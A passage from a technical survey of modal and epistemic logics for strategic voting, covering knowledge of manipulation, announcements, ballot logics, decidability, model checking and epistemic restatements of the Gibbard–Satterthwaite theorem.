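| a pessimistic manipulation | ⋁_q ⋁_x (Kᵢ beatsᵢ(*q*, *x*) ∧ ¬Kᵢ beatsᵢ(sincere, *x*)) |

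The first two formulas differ only in the order of "knows" and "there is a ballot". In the earlier Borda election, the first is true for voter 1 and the second is false, because each of the two profiles she considers possible has a ballot that helps her, but no single ballot helps her in both.

The published versions are easier to misread. Bakhtiari and colleagues write both formulas with a variable for the profile but don't specify where "for every profile" belongs. In the de re formula, that phrase has to come after the choice of ballot. If a reader puts it at the front, the ballot can vary with the profile, and the formula expresses de dicto knowledge instead.

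### Announcements, declared votes and equilibria

The formula [φ]ψ means that ψ is true after a public announcement of φ. If φ is false, nobody can truthfully announce it, and the formula counts as true. In state *t* of the film election, Sunil does not know that Leela prefers *a* to *c*, but he does once someone announces it:

¬K₂(*a* ≻₁ *c*) ∧ [*a* ≻₁ *c*]K₂(*a* ≻₁ *c*).

Announcing a statement can also make it false. Suppose someone announces in *t* that Leela prefers *a* to *c* and Sunil does not know it. This statement is true only in *t*, so the announcement removes every other state. Sunil then knows Leela's preference, so the statement is no longer true.

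The earlier result that de re knowledge of manipulation survives every announcement is now a single formula, true in every model for every φ:

⋁_q Kᵢ helpsᵢ(*q*) → [φ] ⋁_q Kᵢ helpsᵢ(*q*).

Bakhtiari and colleagues provide a complete proof system, in which every formula true in all knowledge profiles has a proof. They use whole profiles as the basic statements and add two axioms to the standard logic of public announcements: each state has exactly one profile, and each voter knows her own ranking. In this system, any formula with announcements is provably equivalent to one without them. For example, [φ]Kᵢψ is equivalent to φ → Kᵢ[φ]ψ, which moves the announcement inside the knowledge operator, and further steps eliminate it. Announcements therefore make formulas shorter but do not allow any new claims.

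Van Ditmarsch and colleagues use separate symbols for declared votes. The statement *a* ≫ᵢ *b* means that voter *i* has declared a ballot with *a* above *b*. All such statements are false at first, and declaring a vote makes the relevant ones true. A voter can also commit to her sincere ballot without revealing it. Her declared vote then matches her true ranking in each state, so the others remain as unsure of her ballot as they are of her preferences.

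Conditional equilibrium is harder to express, and the formula Bakhtiari and colleagues give for it is stricter than their own definition. The formula requires that no voter could gain in any single state, whereas the definition compares worst outcomes across an information set. In the film election with states *t* and *u*, it is a conditional equilibrium for Leela to vote for her favourite in each state and Sunil to vote *b*. But the formula is false in *u*, where Leela votes *c* and Sunil would gain by also voting *c*.

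A formula that fits the definition needs the knowledge operator. It should require, for every voter, ballot *q* and candidate *x*, that if the voter knows that switching to *q* would elect someone she prefers to *x*, she also knows that the current plan elects someone she prefers to *x*. Sunil's plan passes because voting *c* might elect *a*, his last choice, whereas voting *b* never does.

### Van Eijck's logic of ballots

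Van Eijck's strategy logic starts from ballots instead of preferences. A state is a list of everyone's current votes, and formulas describe what happens when some voters change theirs. The logic adapts propositional dynamic logic, which computer scientists use to reason about what is true after a program runs.

A ballot vector has one entry for each voter. The entry can be a particular vote, the symbol !! ("keeps her current vote") or the symbol ?? ("votes anything"). Suppose the current votes in the three-voter plurality election are *b*, *a*, *c*:

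| Vector | Meaning | Possible results |
|---|---|---|
| (!!, !!, *b*) | voter 3 switches to *b*; the others keep their votes | *b*, *a*, *b* |
| (??, ??, *b*) | voter 3 votes *b*; the others vote anything | nine lists of votes |
| (??, *c*, *c*) | voters 2 and 3 vote *c*; voter 1 votes anything | three lists of votes |

If γ is a vector, [γ]φ means that φ is true after every possible result, and ⟨γ⟩φ means that φ is true after at least one. With these current votes, [(!!, !!, *b*)] "*b* wins" is true, but [(??, ??, *b*)] "*b* wins" is false because voters 1 and 2 might both vote *a*. The formula [(??, *c*, *c*)] "*c* wins" is true, so voters 2 and 3 can together force a win for *c*.

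Van Eijck represents preferences by payoffs. Let *u*ᵢ be voter *i*'s payoff from the current votes, and let (*i*, !!) stand for any change of vote by *i* while the others keep theirs. The current votes are a Nash equilibrium if this formula is true:

⋀ᵢ ⋁ᵥ (*u*ᵢ ≥ *v* ∧ [(*i*, !!)] ¬(*u*ᵢ > *v*)).

In words, for every voter there is a value *v* such that she gets at least *v* now and could not get more than *v* by changing her vote alone. When the votes are *b*, *a*, *c*, candidate *a* wins and voter 3 gets 0. She could get 1 by switching to *b*, so the formula is false. When the votes are *b*, *a*, *b*, the formula is true because voter 1 has his favourite, voter 2 cannot change the result, and any switch by voter 3 would elect *a*. Van Eijck also expresses strategy-proofness in this logic.

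Dynamic logic has symbols for doing one thing after another, choosing between actions, testing a condition and repeating an action any number of times. Van Eijck combines them to describe tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying an opponent's last move. The same symbols can also describe the repeated polls discussed earlier. Let β be the action in which one voter changes her vote and gets a winner she prefers. The formula [β\*]⟨β\*⟩Nash means that after any series of such changes, some further series leads to an equilibrium.

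Checking whether a formula is true in a given model is PTIME-complete, so a fast algorithm exists. But the models grow exponentially with the number of voters, so checking can still be slow when there are many. Under plurality with three candidates, three voters need 27 states and ten need 59,049. Satisfiability, the question of whether a formula is true in any model, is EXPTIME-complete and can take exponential time.

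The epistemic extension adds operators for what each voter knows. It includes the epistemic lift of a voting game, in which each voter knows the game and her own vote but not the others' votes. In the lift of the three-voter election, voter 3 never knows that switching to *b* would help her, because the other two might both have voted *a*. Van Eijck gives a complete proof system for lifts, but states the complexity results only for the logic without knowledge operators.

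Voters are unsure about different things in the two frameworks. In van Eijck's models, payoffs depend only on the votes, so voters know each other's preferences and may be unsure only about how the others vote. In the basic language of van Ditmarsch and colleagues, voters are unsure about preferences, and questions about manipulation assume that the others vote sincerely. To represent a voter who is unsure both what the others want and whether they vote sincerely, a model must include both true rankings and ballots.

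Van Eijck's logic does not describe how knowledge develops over time. The logic in Huang and van der Meyden's *A Temporal Logic of Strategic Knowledge* (2014) does, though it is not specifically about voting. It has an operator for what a player could work out if she also knew someone's strategy, her own or another player's. This operator makes it possible to distinguish knowing that some strategy works (de dicto) from knowing which one does (de re). Checking a formula is PSPACE-complete, so the memory needed grows only polynomially, though the time may grow exponentially.

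### Logics of voting rules

Other logics describe the rules themselves and leave out what voters know. Thomas Ågotnes, Wiebe van der Hoek and Michael Wooldridge developed one for combining preferences or judgments. One of its operators means "at every profile". Bakhtiari and colleagues note that this operator is similar to their knowledge operator, which covers only the profiles that a voter considers possible. The "at every profile" operator corresponds to the knowledge of an outsider who has no information about the voters.

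Nicolas Troquard, van der Hoek and Wooldridge designed a logic for resolute rules in *Reasoning about Social Choice Functions* (2011). It is expressively complete, meaning that every such rule has a formula that characterises it. They use it to study whether a rule is strategy-proof. In *Proving Classical Theorems of Social Choice Theory in Modal Logic*, Giovanni Ciná and Ulle Endriss apply a fragment of this logic to Arrow's theorem, an impossibility result about combining rankings.

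Alpay and Başaran (2026), in *Biprofile Deviation Logic*, put true and reported rankings side by side. Each state is a pair (*R*, *P*), where *R* is the profile of true rankings and *P* the profile of submitted ballots. The formula ⟨*C*⟩φ means that the voters in group *C* can change their ballots so that φ becomes true. Their true rankings stay the same. Voter *i* has a manipulation in a sincere state if this formula is true:

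⋁_{x,y} ("*x* wins" ∧ *y* ≻ᵢ *x* ∧ ⟨*i*⟩ "*y* wins").

Alpay and Başaran illustrate it with the same three-voter plurality election, where it is true for voter 3.

Their main axiom is that ⟨*C*⟩⟨*D*⟩φ is equivalent to ⟨*C* ∪ *D*⟩φ. For example, if voter 1 changes his ballot and then voter 3 changes hers, they can reach exactly the states they could reach by changing their ballots at the same time. The axiom can fail after a public announcement removes some states. Suppose that voters 1 and 2 have each submitted either *abc* or *bac*, and someone announces that their ballots are the same. Only the pairs (*abc*, *abc*) and (*bac*, *bac*) remain. The two voters can get from one pair to the other by switching together, but not one after the other, because the announcement removed the mixed pairs. Alpay and Başaran prove that the axiom still holds exactly when the remaining states include all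 the intermediate states it requires.

One cannot simply add announcements to a biprofile model, because an announcement removes states, which also removes ballots that voters could have switched to. In a knowledge profile, an announcement removes possibilities about the other voters but leaves each voter free to submit any ballot.

The table shows what each logic can express:

| Logic | True rankings | Submitted ballots | Knowledge | Announcements |
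|---|---|---|---|---|
| van Ditmarsch and colleagues | yes | once declared | yes | yes |
| Bakhtiari and colleagues | yes | no | yes | yes |
| van Eijck, basic | as fixed payoffs | yes | no | no |
| van Eijck, epistemic | as fixed payoffs | yes | yes | no |
| Ågotnes and coauthors | not separate from ballots | yes | no | no |
| Troquard and coauthors | yes | yes | no | no |
| Ciná and Endriss | not separate from ballots | yes | no | no |
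| Alpay and Başaran | yes | yes | no | only by removing states from a model |

### When no algorithm can decide

A logic is undecidable if no algorithm can determine, for every formula, whether some model makes it true. In 2021, Erik Parmann and Ågotnes reported the result stated in their paper's title, *Reasoning about Strategic Voting in Modal Logic Quickly Becomes Undecidable*.

This cannot happen if the numbers of voters and candidates are both fixed. There are then finitely many resolute rules, so a computer could in principle try them all, although three voters and three candidates already allow 3²¹⁶ rules, or about 10¹⁰³. Undecidability therefore requires some quantity, such as the number of candidates, to have no limit.

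According to the abstract of an earlier talk by Parmann, in ILLC's *10 June 2011, Computational Social Choice Seminar, Erik Parmann* (2011), a very simple part of a logic for the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is closely connected to "products of S5 frames", which are grids with one dimension for each voter. A profile is a point in the grid, and a voter who changes her ballot moves the point along her own dimension. An algorithm can decide the logic of two-dimensional grids, but none can decide the logic of grids with three or more dimensions of unlimited size. The undecidability therefore probably arises when at least three voters change their ballots independently and the supply of possible ballots is unlimited.

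The language of Bakhtiari and colleagues can express voters' knowledge and is still decidable for any fixed set of voters and candidates, even though a knowledge profile can have any number of states. Its models need not form complete grids.

### How many states a computer has to handle

With *n* voters and *m* candidates, there are (*m*!)ⁿ profiles. A model that separates true rankings from ballots needs the square of that number of combinations. To test whether a rule is strategy-proof, a program compares the sincere ballot with each of the *m*! − 1 misreports, for every voter at every profile.

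| Voters | Candidates | Profiles | Pairs of true and submitted profiles | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 216 | 46,656 | 3,240 |
| 3 | 4 | 13,824 | about 191 million | 953,856 |
| 4 | 4 | 331,776 | about 110 billion | about 31 million |
| 5 | 4 | 7,962,624 | about 63 trillion | about 916 million |

Accounting for poll information takes little extra work. The program makes the same comparisons, groups them by what the voter would know after the poll, and looks for a misreport that helps the voter in at least one case in a group without hurting the voter in any other.

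The way a program stores voters' knowledge greatly affects how much it has to store. Suppose four voters rank four candidates and each knows only her own ranking. A list of all pairs of states that one voter cannot tell apart would have about 4.6 billion entries. If the program instead labels each state with her ranking, it needs only 331,776 labels, one for each profile. Models of higher-order knowledge can have more states than there are profiles, because many states can share the same profile.

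Restricting the possible rankings also reduces the number of profiles. Suppose the candidates stand on a line from left to right, and of any two candidates on the same side of her favourite, a voter prefers the one closer to that favourite. Alpay and Başaran point out that with m candidates, this leaves 2ᵐ⁻¹ possible rankings for each voter. With five voters and four candidates, the number of profiles falls from 7,962,624 to 32,768.

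### Checks that include what voters know

Epistemic model checkers such as DEMO and SMCDEL take a model and a formula about knowledge and determine in which states the formula is true. They can also update the model after an announcement. The film election has three states and is simple to check by hand, but even slightly larger examples are easy to get wrong.

The student report *Bridging Social Choice and Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Müller, Wallinga and colleagues, 2026) works through such an example by hand. Three voters rank three candidates and at first know only their own rankings, so the model has 216 states. Voters 1 and 2 rank *a*, *b*, *c*, and voter 3 ranks *c*, *b*, *a*. A sincere poll publishes the Borda scores 4, 3 and 2, which leaves 15 states. Voter 3 can now work out the whole profile, because the other two ballots must both be *a*, *b*, *c* to give the remaining points. Voters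 1 and 2 each still consider six states possible.

Voter 3 then submits *b*, *c*, *a*, which produces a tie between *a* and *b*, and a second poll publishes the scores 4, 4 and 1. Everyone knows that only voter 3 is strategic, and knows how she chooses her ballots. The others can therefore infer that she prefers *b* to *a* but does not rank *b* first. This leaves only the true state, so her misreport has revealed her true ranking. Voters who did not know who was strategic could not draw this conclusion.

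The report also wrongly claims that nothing is common knowledge after the first poll, a mistake that a model checker would have caught. The published scores are common knowledge, and so is everything that follows from them. For example, it is common knowledge that at least one voter ranks *a*, *b*, *c*, because this is true in all 15 states.

Researchers have also written programs for particular questions about partly informed voters. Holliday and Pacuit, for example, used one to count the profiles in which a voter who is unsure of the rule has a safe misreport. Such a program does not need a general logical language, but a new question may require a new program.

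Research on electronic voting has used verification tools that account for agents' limited information. Jamroga, Knapik and Kurpiewski modelled Selene, a voting protocol that protects voters from coercion, and ran preliminary checks using a logic of strategic ability. In that logic, a player's choices can depend only on what she currently observes. *Verification of Multi-Agent Properties in Electronic Voting*, by Kurpiewski, Jamroga and colleagues, presents a further case study. The work on Selene mainly concerns what a coercer can achieve, not whether voters gain by misreporting their rankings.

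Strategy logic is more expressive, because its formulas can name strategies and express claims about all of them or at least one. This makes checking much harder. Huang and van der Meyden note that the complexity for the original version is non-elementary, meaning that no fixed tower of exponentials bounds it. Munyque Mittelmann and coauthors have used variants of strategy logic to verify mechanisms, for example in *Formal Verification and Synthesis of Mechanisms for Social Choice* (2025). "Synthesis" means constructing a mechanism from a list of required properties.

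### Checks that leave knowledge out

A SAT solver searches for an assignment of truth values that makes a formula of propositional logic true, or proves that none exists. To search for a strategy-proof rule for three voters and three candidates, one can use a variable for each statement "candidate *x* wins at profile *P*", which makes 648 variables. Each possible manipulation becomes a constraint. In the three-voter election, for example, *a* cannot win at the sincere profile if *b* wins when voter 3 puts *b* first. If no assignment satisfies all the constraints, no such rule exists.

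Brandl, Brandt and colleagues (2019), in *Strategic Abstention Based on Preference Extensions*, used this method to prove an impossibility theorem about voters who gain by abstaining. They reduced the theorem to a very large but finite problem, and the solver showed that it had no solution. They then found a minimal set of constraints that contradict each other and turned it into a proof that people can read.

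Proof assistants check each step in the proof of a general theorem, which can cover any number of voters. Tobias Nipkow verified the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem in the proof assistant Isabelle in 2009. Holliday, Chase Norman and Pacuit formalised part of voting theory in the proof assistant Lean in 2021. Alpay and Başaran used Lean to prove a few small lemmas about their models. They also used Alloy, a program that searches for small counterexamples, on models with at most six states. They proved their completeness theorem on paper. None of these proofs includes an operator for what voters know.

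A SAT solver searching for a voting rule could take voters' information into account. For each information set and each misreport, the formula would require that the misreport either hurts the voter in at least one profile in the set or helps her in none. This is straightforward if a poll publishes the majority graph, because the information sets are then the same for every rule. If the poll publishes the winner, the information sets depend on the rule being sought, so the formula has to cover every possible division of the profiles into information sets. The simplest case is a voter with no information, who has one information set for each ranking she could hold. With four voters and three candidates, the search would cover rules defined on 1,296 profiles. Reijngoud and Endriss's counterexample to the original theorem on Condorcet-consistent rules is an election of this size.

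## The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem restated with knowledge

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that a strategy-proof rule for three or more candidates has a dictator if every candidate can win. Neither "strategy-proof" nor "dictator" refers to what anyone knows. In 2013, van Eijck proposed versions of both that do, and left three questions open:

- Must a dictator know that he is one?
- Does the theorem still hold if voters can sometimes gain by misreporting but never know that they can?
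- What must voters know for the theorem to hold?

Pacuit claimed in 2006 that the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem is "effective" only if voters have a certain amount of information. Unless a source is named, the answers below are derived from the definitions and are not published theorems.

### Dictators who know and dictators who do not

Van Eijck calls a player a dictator if there is a payoff *v* such that, at every profile, no other player gets more than *v* and he can get at least *v* by changing his own move. For player *i*, the formula is

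⋁ᵥ ⋀ⱼ [(??)] (¬(*u*ⱼ > *v*) ∧ ⟨(*i*, !!)⟩ *u*ᵢ ≥ *v*),

where *j* ranges over the other players and [(??)] means "at every profile". A *knowing dictator* is a player who knows that this formula is true of him.

The formula for dictatorship covers all profiles, so its truth value is the same throughout a game. In an epistemic lift, every situation that a player considers possible belongs to the same game, so if a player is a dictator, all players know it, including the dictator.

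This can fail if a player does not know which game he is in. Van Eijck's example uses the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each cooperate (*c*) or defect (*d*). Each cell shows player 1's payoff, then player 2's:

| | Player 2 plays *c* | Player 2 plays *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays *c* | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Player 1 plays *d* | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose player 1 has committed to cooperating, which leaves only the top row. Player 1 can then get at most 2, and player 2 can always get 3 by defecting, so player 2 is a dictator. But player 2 has not heard of the commitment and thinks the two of them may be playing the full game. Player 2 is not a dictator in the full game, because player 1 can get 3, and player 2 can get at most 1 if player 1 defects. Player 2 is therefore a dictator without knowing it, although player 1 knows it.

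A player is a knowing dictator exactly when he is a dictator in every game he considers possible. He may be unsure which of these games is being played, and the game need not be common knowledge.

A voter is a dictator in the theorem's sense if her favourite wins at every profile. Only one rule makes a given voter a dictator, so she knows that she is one only if she knows the rule. Van Eijck's models cannot represent a voter who is unsure of the rule, because the winner depends only on the ballots. Two games in the same model can differ in which ballots are available, but they use the same rule to count them.

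A dictator who does not know the rule may vote against her own interests. In the first three-voter election, voter 3 ranks *c*, *b*, *a*, and the others vote *b* and *a*. Suppose she knows this but cannot tell whether the organiser will use plurality or count only her ballot:

| Voter 3's vote | Winner under plurality | Winner if only her ballot counts |
|---|---|---|
| *c* | *a* | *c* |
| *b* | *b* | *b* |

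If she wants the best guaranteed outcome, she votes *b*. If hers is the only ballot that counts, she gets her second choice instead of her favourite. That rule is strategy-proof, but she misreports her preferences because she does not know it is the rule in use.

### Dictators that the theorem does not recognise

A dictator in the theorem's sense gets her favourite whatever her ranking is. Van Eijck's formula for a dictator uses one fixed list of payoffs, so a voter can satisfy it even when the rule has no dictator. In the earlier film election, Leela and Sunil vote by plurality and ties go to *b*, so either of them can elect *b* by voting for it. If *b* is Leela's favourite, she can always get the highest payoff, so she satisfies the formula. If *b* is Sunil's favourite too, they both satisfy it. But Leela is not a dictator in the theorem's sense, because if her favourite were *a*, Sunil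 could stop *a* from winning by voting for *b*.

The slides for van Eijck's conference talk contain a different formula, in which *v* can vary from profile to profile. This makes it easier to be a dictator. Suppose three voters with the same ranking vote by plurality. They all get the same payoff at every profile, so each can match the others by keeping her current vote. All three are therefore dictators under the slides' formula, but none is under the paper's, because any two of them can elect the candidate all three like least.

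### When nobody knows of a manipulation

Van Eijck suggests an epistemic version of strategy-proofness, which requires that voters not know they can gain by voting strategically. The strongest form of this condition rules out even de dicto knowledge. If voters know only their own rankings, every rule that elects a unanimous favourite satisfies even this form because, as argued earlier, each voter must consider it possible that all the others share her ranking.

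Bakhtiari and colleagues prove this for plurality but credit it to Conitzer and colleagues, who had shown that voters in this position have no dominating manipulation under a variety of rules. But that result excludes only de re knowledge, since a voter can have de dicto knowledge without a dominating manipulation, as in the earlier Borda election. The argument also works for any number of voters, while the theorems on dominating manipulations often require a minimum number.

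With two or more voters and three or more candidates, any candidate can win under plurality, and no voter is a dictator. Plurality also meets the epistemic version of strategy-proofness when voters know only their own rankings. This version is therefore too weak to imply the theorem's conclusion.

Knowing the others' preferences does not change this if their ballots remain unknown. Suppose at least three voters use plurality and everyone knows everyone's payoffs. Each voter must still consider it possible that all the others have voted for the same candidate, in which case her own vote makes no difference.

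Some rules fail the epistemic version of strategyproofness. If a rule elects whichever candidate voter 1 ranks last, voter 1 knows that reversing her ballot will elect her favourite. She has de re knowledge of a manipulation without knowing anything about the other voters.

### What a voter must be able to rule out

A voter knows de dicto that she can manipulate only if she can rule out every profile in which her favourite wins, her ballot makes no difference, or she could change the winner only to someone she likes less.

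In the first three-voter election, this leaves eight of the 36 possible pairs of ballots from the other voters. In each of the eight, one of them puts *a* first and the other puts *b* first. The table shows whether different polls give voter 3 this knowledge, if everyone answers sincerely:

| The poll publishes | Pairs she considers possible | Pairs in which she can manipulate | Does she know that she can? |
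|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 36 | 8 | no |
| the winner | 12 | 8 | no |
| the majority graph | 3 | 2 | no |
| the plurality scores | 8 | 8 | yes |
| the weighted majority graph | 2 | 2 | yes |
| every ballot | 1 | 1 | yes |

The majority graph leaves fewer possibilities than the plurality scores, but in one of them both of the other voters put *b* first and she cannot change the result. The effect of a poll therefore depends on which pairs it rules out, not on how many.

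Suppose there are at least three voters and the rule elects any candidate whom more than half of them rank first. If a poll reveals only that *w* wins, a voter cannot know that she has a manipulation, because for all she knows everyone else ranks *w* first, in which case *w* wins whatever she submits. Plurality, the alternative vote and every Condorcet-consistent rule meet this condition. Several of these rules do give voters dominating manipulations when a poll reveals the winner, so they fail the dominance test but pass the test based on knowledge.

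If voters know every ballot, any voter who has a manipulation knows about it, so the theorem applies in full. Reijngoud and Endriss generalise the theorem to cases where each voter can work out who would win for each ballot she might cast.

Under some rules, a voter needs complete information to know that she can manipulate. Take any profile *P* with at least two voters and three candidates, and a rule that elects voter 1's favourite at every profile except *P*, where it elects her second choice. At *P*, she can get her favourite elected by swapping two candidates lower on her ballot, because the submitted ballots then no longer match *P*. Any other voter can affect the result only if everyone else votes as in *P*. So any voter can manipulate only if all the other ballots match *P*, and she cannot know that she can manipulate unless she knows all those ballots.

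When "can manipulate" becomes "knows that she can manipulate", the theorem therefore holds for every rule only if, for each profile *P*, some voter has complete information either at *P* or at a profile that differs from *P* only in her own ranking. No real election would use the rule in this argument, but the argument shows that a poll too coarse to reveal every ballot does not give voters enough information for the theorem to hold for every rule. Such a poll may still be enough for familiar rules.

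### Versions of the theorem that need less information

The theorem holds even when voters know less, if a voter needs only a good reason to misreport rather than certainty of gaining. Endriss (2017) treats Slinko and White's safe misreports as a case of incomplete information, with one possible profile for each number of like-minded voters who might misreport in the same way. The theorem still holds in this case because a safe misreport has to help for only some of these numbers.

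McLennan (2007), in *Manipulation in Elections with Uncertain Preferences*, considers voters who know none of the other voters' rankings and think they are independent draws from the same distribution. A rule, which may use chance, is *weakly strategy-proof* if no misreport can raise a voter's expected utility under any such distribution and any utilities that fit her ranking.

By McLennan's theorem, when there are at least three candidates, the only anonymous, Pareto optimal and weakly strategy-proof rule is random dictatorship, with every voter equally likely to be the dictator. Random dictatorship is not resolute when there are two or more voters, so no resolute rule then meets all three conditions.

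Plurality shows how weak strategy-proofness differs from the epistemic version. Suppose voter 3, who ranks *c*, *b*, *a*, thinks each of the other two will vote *a* or *b* with equal probability. Voting *b* changes the winner from *a* to *b* half the time and never hurts her, so plurality is not weakly strategy-proof. But if she knows only her own ranking, she must allow that both others might vote *c*, so she does not know that she can gain. Weak strategy-proofness requires sincerity under every belief of this kind, however poorly founded, whereas the epistemic version depends only on what voters know.

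The belief must still treat the other voters alike. If a voter thinks that voter 1 might have ranking *P* and voter 2 ranking *Q*, she must consider the reverse equally likely. Under a rule that treats voters differently, gains in one case could then cancel losses in the other, so McLennan assumes anonymity.

A key step in McLennan's draft compares two ballots that have the same group of candidates at the top in different orders. McLennan chooses a belief that makes one combination of rankings where the misreport helps much more likely than the others where it helps, but overlooks combinations where the misreport hurts, which might be more likely still. One can close this gap by choosing from all the combinations where the two ballots give the group different chances of winning. Either ballot could be the sincere one, so a voter whose sincere ballot does worse at the chosen combination has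 a reason to submit the other.

### Testing the formula for strategy-proofness

Van Eijck also states that one can prove the original theorem in his logic. The proof needs a formula for strategy-proofness, which he gives as

[(??)] ⋀ᵢ ⋁ᵥ (*u*ᵢ ≥ *v* ∧ ¬⟨(*i*, !!)⟩ *u*ᵢ > *v*).

This is his formula for a Nash equilibrium with "at every profile" in front, so it requires that no voter could gain by changing her ballot at any profile, including those where she is already misreporting.

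A two-voter dictatorship is a simple test, because it is strategy-proof and the formula should be true of it. Suppose voter 1 is the dictator, her true ranking is *a*, *b*, *c*, and her payoffs are 2, 1 and 0:

| Voter 1 submits | Winner | Her payoff | Highest payoff she could get |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a b c* | *a* | 2 | 2 |
| *b a c* | *b* | 1 | 2 |
| *c b a* | *c* | 0 | 2 |

The formula is false because she could do better in the second and third rows. But in those rows she would gain by returning to her sincere ballot, which is not a manipulation.

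With fixed payoffs and strict rankings, only a rule that always elects the same candidate satisfies the formula. If a voter can change the winner from *x* to *y* by switching ballots, she prefers one of the two, so she could gain either by switching or by switching back. Van Eijck's version of the theorem also assumes that at least three outcomes are possible. No resolute rule can satisfy both that assumption and the formula, so this version of the theorem is true only because it applies to no rules.

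On another reading, the payoffs come from the submitted ballots. Van Eijck's section on plurality supports this, since the output there includes "the utility vector for the players for that profile". The dictatorship fails on this reading too. If voter 1 submits *a*, *b*, *c* and voter 2 submits *c*, *b*, *a*, voter 2's payoff is 0. If voter 2 then submits *a*, *b*, *c*, the winner is still *a*, but voter 2's payoff rises to 2 because the new ballot ranks *a* first. Under the formula this is a gain, although only the ballot has changed.

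A formula with one list of payoffs cannot distinguish a voter's true ranking from the ballot she submits. Vlek, in *Allan Gibbard*, gives a definition of Gibbard's that does distinguish them, by requiring that every ranking a person might have come with an action that is dominant for it. The biprofile logic of Alpay and Başaran also keeps true and submitted profiles separate, and in it one checks for manipulations only in states where the two are the same. The dictatorship passes this check because voter 1 already has her favourite and voter 2 cannot change the winner.

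Van Eijck's logic can also express strategy-proofness correctly if ballots are full rankings. His language can state that voter *i*'s current ballot is *r*, written here as (*i*: *r*). For every voter *i*, every ballot *r* and every pair of candidates with *y* above *x* in *r*, one can require

[(??)] ((*i*: *r*) ∧ *x* → ¬⟨(*i*, !!)⟩ *y*).

In words, if voter *i*'s ballot is *r* and *x* wins, she cannot elect *y* by changing her ballot. This condition treats her original ballot as her true ranking and still judges the outcome by it after she switches. The dictatorship passes this test. The published paper is an extended abstract whose footnote refers to a full version, so the objection applies to the formula as printed, not to the logic or to everything van Eijck wrote about it.

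The same correction works for the epistemic version. For every voter *i* and ballot *r*, the formula is

[(??)] ((*i*: *r*) → ¬Kᵢ ⋁ (*x* ∧ ⟨(*i*, !!)⟩ *y*)),

where ⋁ covers all pairs with *y* above *x* in *r*. In words, a voter whose true ranking is *r* never knows that she could elect someone she prefers to the winner. If one reads the current ballots as true rankings, an epistemic lift is the model in which voters know only their own rankings, so the formula is true there for plurality. If voters know every ballot, Kᵢ makes no difference and the formula expresses ordinary strategy-proofness, which plurality fails.
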